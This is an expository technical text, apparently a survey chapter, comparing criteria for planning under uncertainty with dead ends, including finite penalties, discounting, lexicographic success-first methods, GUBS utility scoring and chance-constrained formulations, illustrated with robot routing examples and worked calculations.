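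Some compromises are not optimal at any D. Suppose the building also has a lift that costs 13 and succeeds with probability 0.985. It beats the corridor only if D is above 1,800 and the ramp only if D is below 1,400. A designer who wants a success probability of at least 0.985 at the lowest cost would choose the lift, but the planner will not choose it at any penalty.

At a threshold value of the penalty D, two policies have the same expected cost but may have very different chances of success. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.5, and another costs 3 and always reaches it. If D is 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the safe one. A planner may return either, so the success probability is 0.5 or 1 depending on how it breaks ties.

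Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, but they say that looking at the problem usually suggests a good value. In their experiments on two families of benchmark problems, a D of 500 was always high enough to give the same policy as the next section's approach, which puts the chance of success first.

Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that no single value of D makes the agent prefer the more reliable policy in every problem. For any D, they construct a problem in which the less reliable of two policies has the lower expected cost. Suppose D is 1,000, and the agent can take either a certain route that costs 1,001 or a gamble that costs 1 and fails half the time. The gamble has the lower expected cost, at 501, and taking it is correct if a failure really does cost 1,000. The theorem is therefore a problem mainly for designers who have no such price in mind and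 want a value of D that always makes the agent reliable.

### Discounting as a hidden penalty

Many planners use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 instead of an explicit penalty. They multiply a cost incurred after t steps by γᵗ, so even an endless stay in a dead end has a finite total cost.

In the three-route example, suppose each attempt takes one step. The discounted cost of getting stuck is then

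γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ).

The discount factor therefore ranks the routes exactly as a penalty of D = γ/(1 − γ) would:

| γ | Equivalent D | Stairs | Corridor | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | **2.90** | 4.38 | 20.19 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 10.90 | **5.98** | 20.99 |
| 0.9995 | 1,999 | 200.90 | 43.98 | **39.99** |

The robot switches from the stairs to the corridor at a γ of about 0.974, and takes the ramp only if γ is above about 0.9994. Setting γ to 0.99 makes a failure count as much as 99 steps, which someone who chooses that value out of habit may not notice. Discounting differs from using D here only in that it doesn't add a way to quit. With a γ of 0.5, the equivalent D is 1. A robot that could quit would do so at that D, but this one still takes the stairs.

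Freire and Delgado compared the two methods on a model of a person crossing a river above a waterfall. The person can swim at once, walk upstream first to get further from the waterfall, or go all the way to a bridge, which is certain to work but costs 201. They tried penalties D from 1 to 10,000 and discount factors γ from 0.75 to 0.999999999. The methods gave similar trade-offs between cost and success, and both were hard to tune because a high chance of success required a large D or a γ very close to 1.

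In other problems, discounting is a less predictable penalty than D, partly because it penalizes late failures less. With a γ of 0.99, a robot that gets stuck after one step faces a discounted cost of 99, but one that gets stuck after 100 steps faces only about 37.

Another reason is that the hidden penalty depends on the cost per step in the dead end. If that cost is zero, there is no penalty, however close γ is to 1. If the cost per step is 3 when the robot is stuck on the ramp but 1 when it is stuck in the corridor, the total cost is 20 + 0.03 γ/(1 − γ) for the ramp and 4 + 0.02 γ/(1 − γ) for the corridor. The corridor now has the lower cost for every γ, although it fails twice as often.

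*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) reports experiments in which a high discount factor γ worked in two standard test domains but failed in a third. In the two standard domains, all dead ends had the same discounted cost, so a high enough γ led to the most reliable policy. The threshold was 0.95 in one domain and 0.3 in the other, and there was no way to know this in advance. The third domain is a grid in which doors may shut for good. When one pair of doors shuts, every later move costs 1 more. The other pair is on a safer and more direct route, but adds 3 per move. Two discounted planners, run on this grid with γ above 0.99, failed to find the policy with the highest chance of success.

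Freire and Delgado prove that a large enough reward for reaching the goal can correct the ranking, but the designer then has to choose the reward as well as γ. Pereira and de Barros (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, warn that discounting can also make trial-and-error learners worse at reaching the goal. They propose a learning algorithm that uses an explicit finite penalty instead.

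### When cheap failures attract the planner

A more basic objection is that expected cost includes failed runs, so a policy can look good because its failed runs have low cost. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) calls this a failure-seeking bias and gives a counterexample with two routes.

The safe route always reaches the goal and costs 20. The risky route starts with a step that costs 5 and leads to a dead end with probability 0.6. Otherwise the agent goes on to the goal, at a total cost of 25. With a penalty of 10, the expected cost of the risky route is

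0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19.

This is lower than 20, so the planner takes the risky route. Yet that route succeeds only 40% of the time, and even when it succeeds, it costs more than the safe one. Its average is lower because the failures happen early and cost only 15 each.

The example depends on charging the penalty only in the dead end. If the agent may quit anywhere, as in fSSPUDE, it can quit at the start for a penalty of 10, which is better than taking either route. If D is above 20, the safe route is best, and no value of D makes the risky route best.

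A planner that can quit for a penalty D should never choose a risky route over a sure one that costs less than the risky route does when it succeeds. Let V be the risky route's expected cost and C its average cost when it succeeds. If V is above D, quitting is better than taking the risky route. If V is at most D, every failure costs at least V, because it includes the penalty D. Since V is the average over successes, which cost C on average, and failures, which cost at least V, C can't be more than V. The sure route costs less than C, so it is better than the risky one.

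The bias can still appear when both routes are risky. Suppose D is 100 and the agent has these options:

- Route A costs 20 and succeeds with probability 0.90, but the agent finds out only at the end. Its expected cost is 20 + 0.10 × 100 = 30.
- Route B has a first step that costs 1 and fails with probability 0.11. If it works, the rest costs 20 and always succeeds. The expected cost is 1 + 0.89 × 20 + 0.11 × 100 = 29.8.

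Route B wins because it fails before the agent has accumulated much cost, even though it is less likely to succeed and costs 21 rather than 20 when it does. Teichteil-Königsbuch had already seen the same effect with discounting, in a version of the grid where two routes were equally likely to succeed. The planners chose the route whose failures cost less, even though the other cost less on runs that reached the goal.

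The bias is worst when failure carries no penalty, as with the trapdoor in the first section. In *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, Roche, Chanel and Watanabe (2026) find that it is inherent in methods that let an agent give up without penalty. Raising D weakens the bias but may also leave the designer with little control over the balance between cost and safety. In one of their tests, a car crosses a road network where any move may puncture a tyre and only some places have spares. With a penalty of 100, the planner always chose a policy that was certain to succeed. With a penalty of 50, it chose one with a success probability of about 0.94, even when the required minimum was only 0.15. Requiring a minimum limits the bias but does not remove it, because the planner still minimises the same average.

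Whether this is a bias depends on whether the cost of a failed run matters. Roche and colleagues consider drones sent to fight a wildfire. If a drone crashes after ten seconds, it has done nothing to put out the fire, and it would be odd to count the short flight in the policy's favour. The operator wants to know how many drones arrive and how quickly.

Failed runs matter to the music fan who remembers the concert on the day. Suppose the concert is worth 300 to the fan, the regular flight costs 150 and makes the connection 80% of the time, and a private jet costs 10,000. Staying at home loses the concert's value of 300, the regular flight costs 150 + 0.2 × 300 = 210 on average, and the jet costs far more than the concert is worth. The fan should therefore take the regular flight. Kolobov and colleagues set the loss at the price of the ticket, but that money is gone whatever the fan does,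 so the value of the concert is the better measure.

The fan would also be right to prefer a cheap failure. Learning at the local airport that the flight is cancelled, and getting a full refund, is better than paying the fare and getting stranded halfway. For the same reason, Route B is better than Route A if the 20 spent on a failed run is money actually lost and 100 is a good estimate of the cost of failure.

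## Putting the chance of success first

A finite penalty requires the designer to say how bad a failure is, and some designers cannot or will not do that. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of planning an ascent of Mount Everest. A failure may kill the climbers, and they may assign an infinite penalty to their own deaths. The alternative is a lexicographic criterion, which maximises the success probability first and uses cost only to break ties. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

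In the three-route example, the ramp has the highest success probability, at 0.99, so every lexicographic criterion selects it regardless of its cost of 20. Cost matters only when comparing policies that are equally likely to succeed. It is less obvious which costs should count in that comparison, because some runs fail.

### Counting only the runs that succeed

In 2012, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Kolobov and colleagues independently proposed the same tie-break. Teichteil-Königsbuch defined the stochastic safest and shortest path problem (S3P), and Kolobov and colleagues defined iSSPUDE, the infinite-penalty counterpart of fSSPUDE. In both, the best policy is the one with the lowest conditional cost among those that attain P*. The conditional cost is the expected cost over only the runs that reach the goal, so an endless stay in a dead end no longer makes every policy look equally bad.

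Teichteil-Königsbuch illustrates this with an agent that has three ways to begin:

- Action 1 costs 1. It reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a halfway state.
- Action 2 has the same outcomes but costs 2.
- Action 3 earns the agent 1. It leads to the halfway state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a dead end.

From the halfway state, another step costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time. Otherwise it leads to the dead end, where each step costs 0.

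Action 3 has the lowest expected cost, at −0.9, although it succeeds only 5% of the time. The other two both succeed with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so S3P rules out action 3 and compares their conditional costs:

- Action 1: (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.95 ≈ 1.05
- Action 2: (0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 3) / 0.95 ≈ 2.05

(The paper gives the second figure as 1.85, which is an arithmetic slip.) Action 1 is therefore best. If each step in the dead end cost 1, all three expected costs would be infinite, but the two conditional costs would stay the same.

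A planner that ignores cost can return a very poor policy, even if its success probability is optimal. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this on Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which a robot crosses slippery ice with holes in it. On one map, the policy that the model checker Storm returned had the robot wander around one part of the lake until it happened to slip out. Successful runs took 345 steps on average to reach the target, compared with 34 under another policy with the same success probability.

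The researchers then generated 100 random maps. Storm's policy took at least ten times as many steps as necessary on 69 of them, and at least a thousand times as many on 23. On one map it averaged about 149,000 steps when an average of 13 was possible.

### Why the conditional cost is finite

Unlike an SSP, an S3P needs no assumption about costs or which policies exist. Costs may be zero or negative, and every policy may risk a dead end. Teichteil-Königsbuch proves that the success probability and the conditional cost of any stationary policy are still finite.

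The success probability cannot exceed 1, so we only need to show that the conditional cost is finite. There are finitely many states from which the policy has some chance of reaching the goal. We can therefore find a number of steps m and a probability q > 0 such that, from any of these states, the agent reaches the goal within m steps with probability at least q. The probability that it is still in one of these states after k × m steps is then at most (1 − q)^k. Long successful runs are therefore exponentially rare, while the cost of a run grows at most linearly with its length, so the average cost of successful runs is finite.

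The policy never reaches the goal from the remaining states. No successful run passes through them, so the costs the agent incurs there do not matter. By convention, their conditional cost is 0.

A finite model has only finitely many stationary policies, so one of them must be the best. However, Teichteil-Königsbuch's equations for computing an optimal policy are guaranteed to work only if every step outside the goal has a strictly positive cost. iSSPUDE, like fSSPUDE, requires that any policy that may never reach the goal has infinite expected cost.

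### Computing the policy in two stages

Kolobov and colleagues solve iSSPUDE by first computing P* and then turning the rest of the problem into an ordinary SSP:

1. Find P* for every state, which is the MAXPROB problem.
2. Remove the dead ends, and every action that does not attain P*.
3. Multiply the probability of each remaining transition from s to s′ by P*(s′)/P*(s).
4. Solve the resulting SSP.

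Step 3 replaces each transition probability with the probability of that transition given that the run eventually succeeds. Suppose an action leads to two states with probability 1/2 each, and their P* values are 0.8 and 0.4. Then P* before the action is 0.6, and the new probabilities are

0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 2/3 and 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 1/3.

Out of 120 runs, 60 go to each state. From the first, 48 succeed, and from the second, 24. Two thirds of the 72 successful runs therefore pass through the first state. The new probabilities always add up to 1 because the planner has kept only actions for which the average of P* over the next states equals P*(s).

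The conditional cost then satisfies a Bellman equation with these probabilities:

J(s) = min over the remaining actions a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × P*(s′)/P*(s) × J(s′) ].

If the action above costs 2, and the conditional costs from the two next states are 3 and 9, the result is 2 + (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 9 = 7. The original probabilities would give 8, because they put too much weight on the state from which fewer runs succeed.

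The courier robot from the section on reachability shows the whole method. P* is 0.65 at the start, 0.3 on the ledge, and 1 in the hall and at the door. If every action costs 1, the second stage looks like this:

| State | Remaining actions | Outcomes given success | Conditional cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | lift | hall 10/13, ledge 3/13 | 3.54 |
| Hall | walk | door 1 | 3 |
| Door | push | goal 0.5, door 0.5 | 2 |
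| Ledge | wait | ledge 1 | (infinite) |
| Ledge | try | goal 1 | 1 |

"Try" leads to the cellar 70% of the time in the original model, but never in a run that succeeds, so in the modified model it always leads to the goal. "Wait" also attains P*, but waiting for ever now costs 1 per step without reaching the goal, so its total cost is infinite and the planner rejects it. The method needs positive costs because the planner could still choose "wait" if waiting were free.

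Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that the method is correct when cost is the number of steps. For any policy that uses only the remaining actions, the probability of reaching the goal in the new model is the original probability divided by P*(s₀). A policy is therefore proper in the new model exactly when it attains P* in the original. Its expected number of steps in the new model then equals its expected number in the original, conditional on reaching the goal. The computation takes polynomial time.

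The same idea applies to failure states. The first aim is to maximise the probability of never entering one, and the second is to earn the highest average reward over the runs that stay safe. Waiting is harmless here, because an agent that waits in safety for ever has achieved the first aim.

### When failed runs also count

Ignoring failed runs can be a mistake if their cost is real. Suppose policies A and B both succeed with probability 0.9, which is the highest possible. Their average costs are:

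| Policy | Successful runs | Failed runs, up to the dead end | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50 | 9.5 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |

Under S3P and iSSPUDE, A is better, because 5 is less than 6. B is better in the last column, where its value is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 and A's is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5. A's cost is 1 lower than B's on each successful run but 49 higher on each failed one. A would still be better under S3P even if each of its failures had a cost of a million.

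The last column shows the expected cost that Min-Cost given Max-Prob (MCMP) uses to break ties. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) proposed MCMP as a more natural criterion. MCMP also considers only policies that attain P*, but it minimises their expected cost over all runs. To keep this finite, it stops counting a run's cost once the goal is out of reach, with no penalty for entering the dead end.

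When giving up adds no cost, the failure-seeking bias of the last section returns in a mild form. MCMP may rank a policy higher because its failures incur little cost, as it does with B, but only if no other policy has a higher chance of success.

The right tie-break depends on what the cost measures. If the cost is money or fuel, a failed run uses it up too, so MCMP gives the better answer. If the cost is the time until a rescuer arrives, a failed run has no arrival time, so the conditional cost is more sensible. The two criteria agree when P*(s₀) is 1, because then no runs fail under the policies they compare.

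### A linear program over visit counts

The planner can solve MCMP with a linear program. The unknowns are expected visit counts, where x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during a run. A count can be above 1. For example, a robot that pushes the jammed door until it opens pushes twice on average, so the count for pushing is 2.

Two sums describe how runs flow through a state:

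- out(s) = Σ x(s, a), summed over the actions a in s
- in(s) = Σ x(s′, a) T(s′, a, s), summed over all states s′ and their actions a

The first is the expected number of times that the agent acts in s, and the second is the expected number of times that it arrives there from some state. The program, adapted from the version that Grover and colleagues give, minimises the total cost

Σ x(s, a) C(s, a)

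subject to four constraints:

1. x(s, a) ≥ 0. No action happens a negative number of times.
2. out(s) ≤ in(s) for every state except the start and the goals. The agent cannot act in a state more often than it arrives there.
3. out(s₀) ≤ in(s₀) + 1. The same holds at the start, except that each run begins there once.
4. The sum of in(g) over all goals g is at least P*(s₀). The policy must attain the highest possible success probability.

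In an ordinary SSP, the second and third constraints would be equations, because the agent must act every time it reaches a non-goal state. The inequalities let the agent give up and end a run early. The fourth constraint restricts this to dead ends, because ending a run in a state from which the agent could still succeed would lower the total success probability below P*(s₀).

For the courier robot, with every action costing 1, the solution is:

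| Action | Expected count |
|---|---|
| lift | 1 |
| walk | 0.5 |
| push | 1 |
| try | 0.5 |

The flow into the goal is 0.5 × 1 from the door plus 0.3 × 0.5 from the ledge, which adds up to 0.65, as the fourth constraint requires. The remaining 0.35 flows into the cellar and ends there. The total cost is 3. This is lower than the conditional cost of 3.54 for the same policy because MCMP includes the failed runs, which are short.

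The counts define a policy in which the agent takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/out(s). In the example, this policy uses a single action in each state.

Grover and colleagues use the program to measure how easily disturbances such as gusts of wind can break a policy. Each disturbance has a cost of 1, and everything else has a cost of 0. They replace P*(s₀) in the fourth constraint with the failure probability at which the policy no longer meets its requirement. The solution is the smallest expected number of disturbances that an adversary needs to break the policy. The required failure probability may be lower than the highest one the adversary can achieve, so the adversary's best plan may involve random choices. In one of their examples, the adversary always interferes in the first state and interferes with probability 0.2 in the second, for an average of 1.1 disturbances.

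### Reproducing the order with a large penalty

A designer may not need a separate method. Kolobov and colleagues state in a theorem that every problem has a threshold above which any finite penalty D gives fSSPUDE the same optimal policies as iSSPUDE.

To see where the threshold comes from, take a policy with success probability p and expected cost c up to the dead end. With a penalty, its expected cost is c + (1 − p)D. Compare it with a policy that attains P* at a higher cost c*. The more reliable policy is better if

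D > (c* − c) / (P* − p).

The right-hand side is the extra cost per failure prevented, as in the last section. A finite model has finitely many stationary policies, so this value has a maximum, and any D above that maximum puts the success probability first. For the three routes, the maximum is 1,600.

The theorem is correct about the success probability but too strong about the tie-break. When two policies have the same success probability, the penalty term (1 − p)D is the same for both, so only c matters, and c includes the cost of failed runs. For policies A and B, the totals are 9.5 + 0.1D and 5.5 + 0.1D, so B is better at every D, but iSSPUDE selects A. The published proof sketch omits this case because it considers only policies whose success probability is below the maximum. A large penalty reproduces MCMP instead.

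The threshold also differs from problem to problem, and no single D exceeds every threshold, because P* − p can be arbitrarily small. If the ramp succeeded with probability 0.981 instead of 0.99, the threshold would rise from 1,600 to 16,000. With a D of 500, which was high enough in Kolobov and colleagues' benchmarks, the planner would choose the corridor in either case. A designer who doesn't know the threshold can check a candidate D by computing P* separately and comparing it with the success probability of the resulting policy.

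Discounting can produce a lexicographic order too, if the designer rewards success instead of charging for each step. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use this to train language models that write out their reasoning before giving an answer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. Each token of reasoning, which is a word or part of a word, multiplies the reward by a factor γ slightly below 1. If p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the runs that end in one, the expected reward is approximately

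p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

As γ approaches 1, the second factor also approaches 1, so p determines the ranking and L only breaks ties. The tie-break is conditional on success, as in S3P, because a wrong answer gets no reward whatever its length.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem. Suppose a language model can be right 80% of the time after 1,000 tokens or 79% of the time after 500. The more accurate option has the higher discounted value only if γ is above about 0.999975. In tests on mathematics problems, Ayoub and colleagues substantially shortened the models' reasoning without losing accuracy.

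### The price of strict priority

The main objection to all these criteria is that they put no limit on the cost of a small gain in reliability. The ramp costs five times as much as the corridor and raises the success probability by one percentage point. A lexicographic planner would still choose it if it cost 20 million, or if it raised the success probability by only one in a billion. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, object that iSSPUDE, S3P and MCMP make no real compromise between success probability and cost. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, warns that the resulting policies may be too conservative, and instead accepts any policy whose failure probability is below a chosen limit.

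Frozen Lake illustrates this caution. On the map where the best policy takes 34 steps, the shortest path has only 10. The direct route passes a hole, and a robot that tries to go straight past it may slip in. The optimal policy has the robot step back and forth beside the dangerous spot until it happens to slip in the right direction.

Strict priority also makes the choice sensitive to small errors in the model. If the ramp's true success probability is 0.979 rather than 0.99, the corridor has both a higher chance of success and a lower cost. A designer who estimated the two probabilities from a few hundred trials could not tell these cases apart, yet the planner would accept an extra cost of 16 per run because the estimate favored the ramp. With a finite penalty, an error of this size matters less when the costs are far apart. At a D of 100, for example, the planner chooses the corridor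 in both cases.

The case for strict priority is strongest when a failure means a death. Suppose the robot is carrying medicine to a patient who will die without it, and cost is in euros. The ramp then saves one more patient in every 100 runs for 1,600 euros, and few people would refuse to pay that. A penalty of 2,000 would lead to the same choice, but with strict priority nobody has to name a penalty or worry that it is too low. This is an advantage if the extra costs are known to be modest. Strict priority is less attractive if they are large, or if the money or the robot's time could save other patients.

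Strict priority is hard to defend even on Everest. If the goal is to reach the summit, turning back in a storm and dying both have a success probability of 0, so the planner would send the climbers on for a 1% chance of the summit, whatever the danger. If the goal is to get home alive, the planner would keep them at home, because that is the safest policy. Climbers who are willing to turn back accept some risk of death for the summit, but not unlimited risk, and no strict ordering of these two goals describes that preference.

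## Trading cost against the chance of success

A large enough saving can justify any loss of reliability under a finite penalty, whereas no saving can justify even the smallest loss under a lexicographic criterion. Many designers want the agent to accept a little more risk in return for a large saving, but only up to a limit. One way is to cap how much a run's cost can count against it. Another is to require a minimum success probability and minimise cost subject to that, either over all runs or only over successful ones.

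### Scoring runs with a bounded utility

Freire and Delgado designed GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics) to make such trade-offs. A run with total cost C gets the score

- u(C) + K if it reaches the goal,
- u(C) if it does not.

K is a fixed bonus for success, and u is a bounded utility function that decreases as the cost rises. The best policy has the highest expected score.

A convenient utility function is u(C) = exp(−0.1 × C), which falls from 1 at no cost towards 0 at infinite cost. In the three-route example, a robot that gets stuck incurs an infinite cost, so a failed run scores 0. The expected scores are:

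- Stairs: 0.90 × (0.905 + K)
- Corridor: 0.98 × (0.670 + K)
- Ramp: 0.99 × (0.135 + K)

The best route therefore depends on K:

| Bonus K | Best choice | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.97 | Stairs | 0.90 |
| About 1.97 to 52.3 | Corridor | 0.98 |
| Above about 52.3 | Ramp | 0.99 |

If K is larger than the range of u, which is 1 here, every successful run scores higher than every failed one, whatever the runs cost. But a policy with a higher chance of success can still score lower overall. With K = 1.5, the planner still takes the stairs, because successful runs cost less that way, and this outweighs the slightly lower chance of success.

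### How much reliability GUBS can give up

A criterion has α-strong priority for reaching the goal if it never prefers a policy whose success probability is less than α times that of the alternative. The optimal policy then succeeds with probability at least α × P*, where P* is the maximum success probability. Lexicographic criteria have this property with α = 1. A finite penalty D guarantees it only for α = 0, which is no guarantee, because the agent quits at the start if every route costs more than D.

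For a utility between 0 and 1, GUBS guarantees any α below 1 if

K ≥ α / (1 − α).

To see why, compare a policy that succeeds with probability P with a less reliable one that succeeds with probability P′. The first scores at least K × P, even if its successes cost so much that their utility is close to 0. The second scores at most (K + 1) × P′, which it would get if its successes cost nothing and its failures scored 0. The second policy can therefore be better only if P′/P is above K/(K + 1), a ratio that is at least α when K satisfies the condition.

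A K of 19 guarantees an α of 0.95. In the three-route example, the robot must then choose a policy with a success probability of at least 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, which rules out the stairs, so it takes the corridor. Freire and Delgado compare two policies with success probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89 and costs of 1,000 and 1. If K is above 89, the first policy is better, whatever the costs. A designer can therefore choose K without knowing the problem, which is impossible with D or a discount factor.

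A drawback of capping the effect of cost is that a K above about 66 makes the robot take the ramp even if the ramp costs 20 million, since cost can lower a run's score by at most 1. GUBS trades cost against the chance of success only over the range of costs where u changes noticeably, and exp(−0.1 × C) is already below 0.01 at a cost of 47. A designer who expects costs in the hundreds needs a u that falls more slowly.

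Freire and Delgado also tested GUBS on the river problem from the section on penalties. They tried 83 values of K and three currents, which carry the swimmer downstream with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 per step. With K = 1, the theory guarantees a success probability of only 0.5, but the actual probability was above 0.96 in all three currents. In the two weaker currents, GUBS gave about the same trade-offs as a penalty or discounting. In the strongest current, its success probability was lower at the same cost, although a utility function that fell more slowly reduced the gap.

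They attribute this to a risk-averse utility function, but exp(−0.1 × C) is risk-seeking, as Freire and colleagues later described it. A certain cost of 10 has a utility of 0.37, whereas an even chance of 0 or 20 has an expected utility of 0.57. The planner will accept a higher average cost in exchange for a few very low-cost runs.

### Why the cost already spent can matter

In the problems so far, the current state was enough to determine the best action. Under GUBS, the best action may also depend on the cost accumulated so far. For example, when the robot with a K of 19 reaches the point where the three routes begin, it takes the corridor if its accumulated cost is zero and the ramp if that cost is more than about 10.1.

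The reason is that the same extra cost lowers the utility less when the run is already expensive. Going from a cost of 4 to 20 lowers it by 0.535, but going from 24 to 40 lowers it by only 0.072. The bonus K doesn't shrink in this way. For a stationary policy, Freire and colleagues write the expected score from a state s, after a cost of C, as

exp(−0.1 × C) × V(s) + K × P(s),

where V(s) is the expected utility of the remaining cost and P(s) is the success probability. As C grows, the first term vanishes and the second decides. They prove that beyond some cost, which a planner can calculate, the optimal policy is stationary and puts the chance of success first. In the example, this cost is 10.1.

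Whether this is reasonable depends on what the cost measures. A traveller who is already three hours late may not mind another ten minutes. If the cost is money, it is harder to see why the next 16 euros should matter less once a robot has spent 11.

The result also leads to an exact algorithm. The planner first computes the policy for runs with a very high accumulated cost, then works backwards through lower accumulated costs. All costs must be multiples of some unit, so that there are finitely many totals to consider. Storing an action for every combination of state and accumulated cost takes a lot of memory, but Freire and colleagues found that approximate versions could save space with a small loss in performance.

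### Setting the bonus from a required success probability

A designer is more likely to know the success probability they need than the right value of K. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2025), in *Compromis entre sécurité et efficacité*, derive a formula that converts one into the other. For a utility whose lowest value is 0 and a required success probability R below P*, it is enough that

K > (R × U₁ − P* × U₂) / (P* − R).

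Here U₁ is the highest average utility that any policy achieves over its successful runs, and U₂ is the best lexicographic policy's average utility over its successful runs. The proof compares the score of a policy that succeeds with probability below R, which is less than R × (U₁ + K), with the score of the lexicographic policy, which is P* × (U₂ + K). When K exceeds the value given by the formula, the lexicographic policy scores higher, so no policy that fails to meet the requirement can be optimal.

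For the three routes and an R of 0.95, U₁ is 0.905 (the stairs) and U₂ is 0.135 (the ramp). The formula gives

(0.95 × 0.905 − 0.99 × 0.135) / 0.04 ≈ 18.1.

The general α bound would require 23.75, because it does not account for the routes' costs. Computing U₁ can be hard, but the planner can replace it with the utility of the cheapest path to the goal, which is never lower than U₁. In this example the two are equal.

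The formula gives a K that is sufficient but often much larger than necessary. The robot already meets the requirement of 0.95 at a K of 1.97, when it switches to the corridor. The excess is harmless here, but it matters when R is close to P*. For an R of 0.98, the formula gives a K of about 75.3, and the robot takes the ramp at five times the cost, even though the corridor would have met the requirement exactly.

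Roche and colleagues tested a formula of this kind in 2026 on two standard problems, routing aircraft and stacking blocks that may explode. They report a much lower expected cost than with a lexicographic method. They present the formula as a tractable approximation to their real aim, minimising the cost of successful runs subject to a required success probability.

### Limiting the probability of failure

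A more direct approach makes the required success probability a constraint. α-MCMP does this by changing one constraint in the linear program from the last section, so that the flow into the goals must be at least α × P*(s₀) instead of P*(s₀). The program still minimises expected cost over all runs, and its policy depends only on the current state, so the planner needn't track past costs. However, the policy may have to choose actions at random. For the three routes and an α of 0.95, the robot takes the corridor with probability 0.506 and the stairs otherwise, with an average cost of 2.52 and a success probability of exactly 0.9405.

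The exactness is a weakness when the requirement is low. With an α of 0.5, the robot needs a success probability of only 0.495. It takes the stairs 55% of the time and otherwise quits at once, because quitting has no cost and success beyond the requirement earns nothing. GUBS with a K of 1 guarantees the same α, but it always takes the stairs and succeeds 90% of the time. Quitting never improves a GUBS score, because a successful run always scores more than 0.

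A chance-constrained SSP limits the risk of entering failure states instead. Hong and colleagues proposed this framework in 2021. As Roche and colleagues describe it, the designer marks a set of undesirable states and sets the highest acceptable probability of entering one within a fixed number of steps. The planner then minimises expected cost over all runs, and a run stops accumulating cost once it enters such a state. Hong and colleagues' search method first finds a cautious policy that meets the limit, then looks for ones with lower expected cost while time allows.

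This fits cases where the designer cares about specific harms, but the constraint does not require the agent to reach its goal. A robot that enters a harmless dead end and stays there until time runs out satisfies the constraint. If the goal matters too, the designer has to mark dead ends as failure states.

Otsubo limits the probability of not reaching the goal, whatever the reason, and considers minimising either conditional cost, as in S3P, or the cost of all runs, as in MCMP. Since the failure probability is hard to handle directly, Otsubo replaces it with a discounted estimate in which a failed run counts as 1 and a run that succeeds after N steps counts as 1 − γᴺ. The estimate is never below the true probability, so any policy whose estimate is within the limit also has a true failure probability within it. The estimate becomes exact as γ approaches 1.

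Otsubo's test uses a robot that has to avoid two obstacles in a walled square despite random steering errors. The failure probability was limited to 5%. In 100,000 simulated runs, the most reliable policy took a long detour and had 9 collisions and a conditional cost of 19.34. The policy that minimised conditional cost within the limit often took a shorter, narrower route, which lowered the cost to 16.10 but raised the number of collisions to 3,014, or about 3% of runs. The cautious estimate probably explains much of the gap between this rate and the 5% limit, because with Otsubo's γ of 0.999, a run that succeeds after 16 steps counts as 0.016 of a failure.

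### Minimising the cost of successful runs

Roche and colleagues call their version the safety-constrained conditional-cost SSP (SCC-SSP). The designer sets a required success probability, and the planner minimises the conditional cost among the policies that meet it. The problem reduces to S3P if the required probability equals P*, and to an ordinary SSP if there are no dead ends and the required probability is 1.

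For the three routes and a requirement of 0.95, the corridor meets it at a conditional cost of 4. But the robot can do better by drawing lots before it sets off, taking the stairs with probability 0.375 and the corridor with probability 0.625. Its success probability is then

0.375 × 0.90 + 0.625 × 0.98 = 0.95,

and its conditional cost is

(0.375 × 0.90 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.98 × 4) / 0.95 ≈ 2.93.

Drawing lots makes sense for a fleet that makes thousands of trips, because 95% of them will succeed. It is harder to defend for a single mission, because once the robot has drawn the stairs, that trip has a 10% chance of failure, twice what the operator wanted to allow. An operator who needs every trip to meet the requirement should choose the corridor.

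Choosing at random between two options can also beat a compromise that looked sensible earlier. The lift from the section on penalties cost 13 and succeeded with probability 0.985, but it was not optimal for any penalty D. Choosing the corridor or the ramp with equal probability gives the same success probability and a conditional cost of 12.04.

As with GUBS, the best action can depend on the cost already spent. Roche and colleagues prove this with an example that could describe a robot at a stuck gate. Pushing costs 5 and opens the gate with probability 0.1. Otherwise nothing changes, and the robot can try again. Jumping the fence costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.6, but otherwise leads to a dead end. Suppose the required success probability is 0.64. These policies all meet it exactly:

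| Policy | Conditional cost |
|---|---|
| Push once, then jump | 5.84 |
| At every attempt, push with probability 0.53, otherwise jump | 6.13 |
| Draw lots once: always push (10%) or jump at once (90%) | 8.66 |

The first policy is the best, but the robot is outside the same closed gate before and after its push, so it can tell the two situations apart only by remembering that it has already spent 5. Roche and colleagues also prove that the agent never needs to remember anything about the past except how much it has spent.

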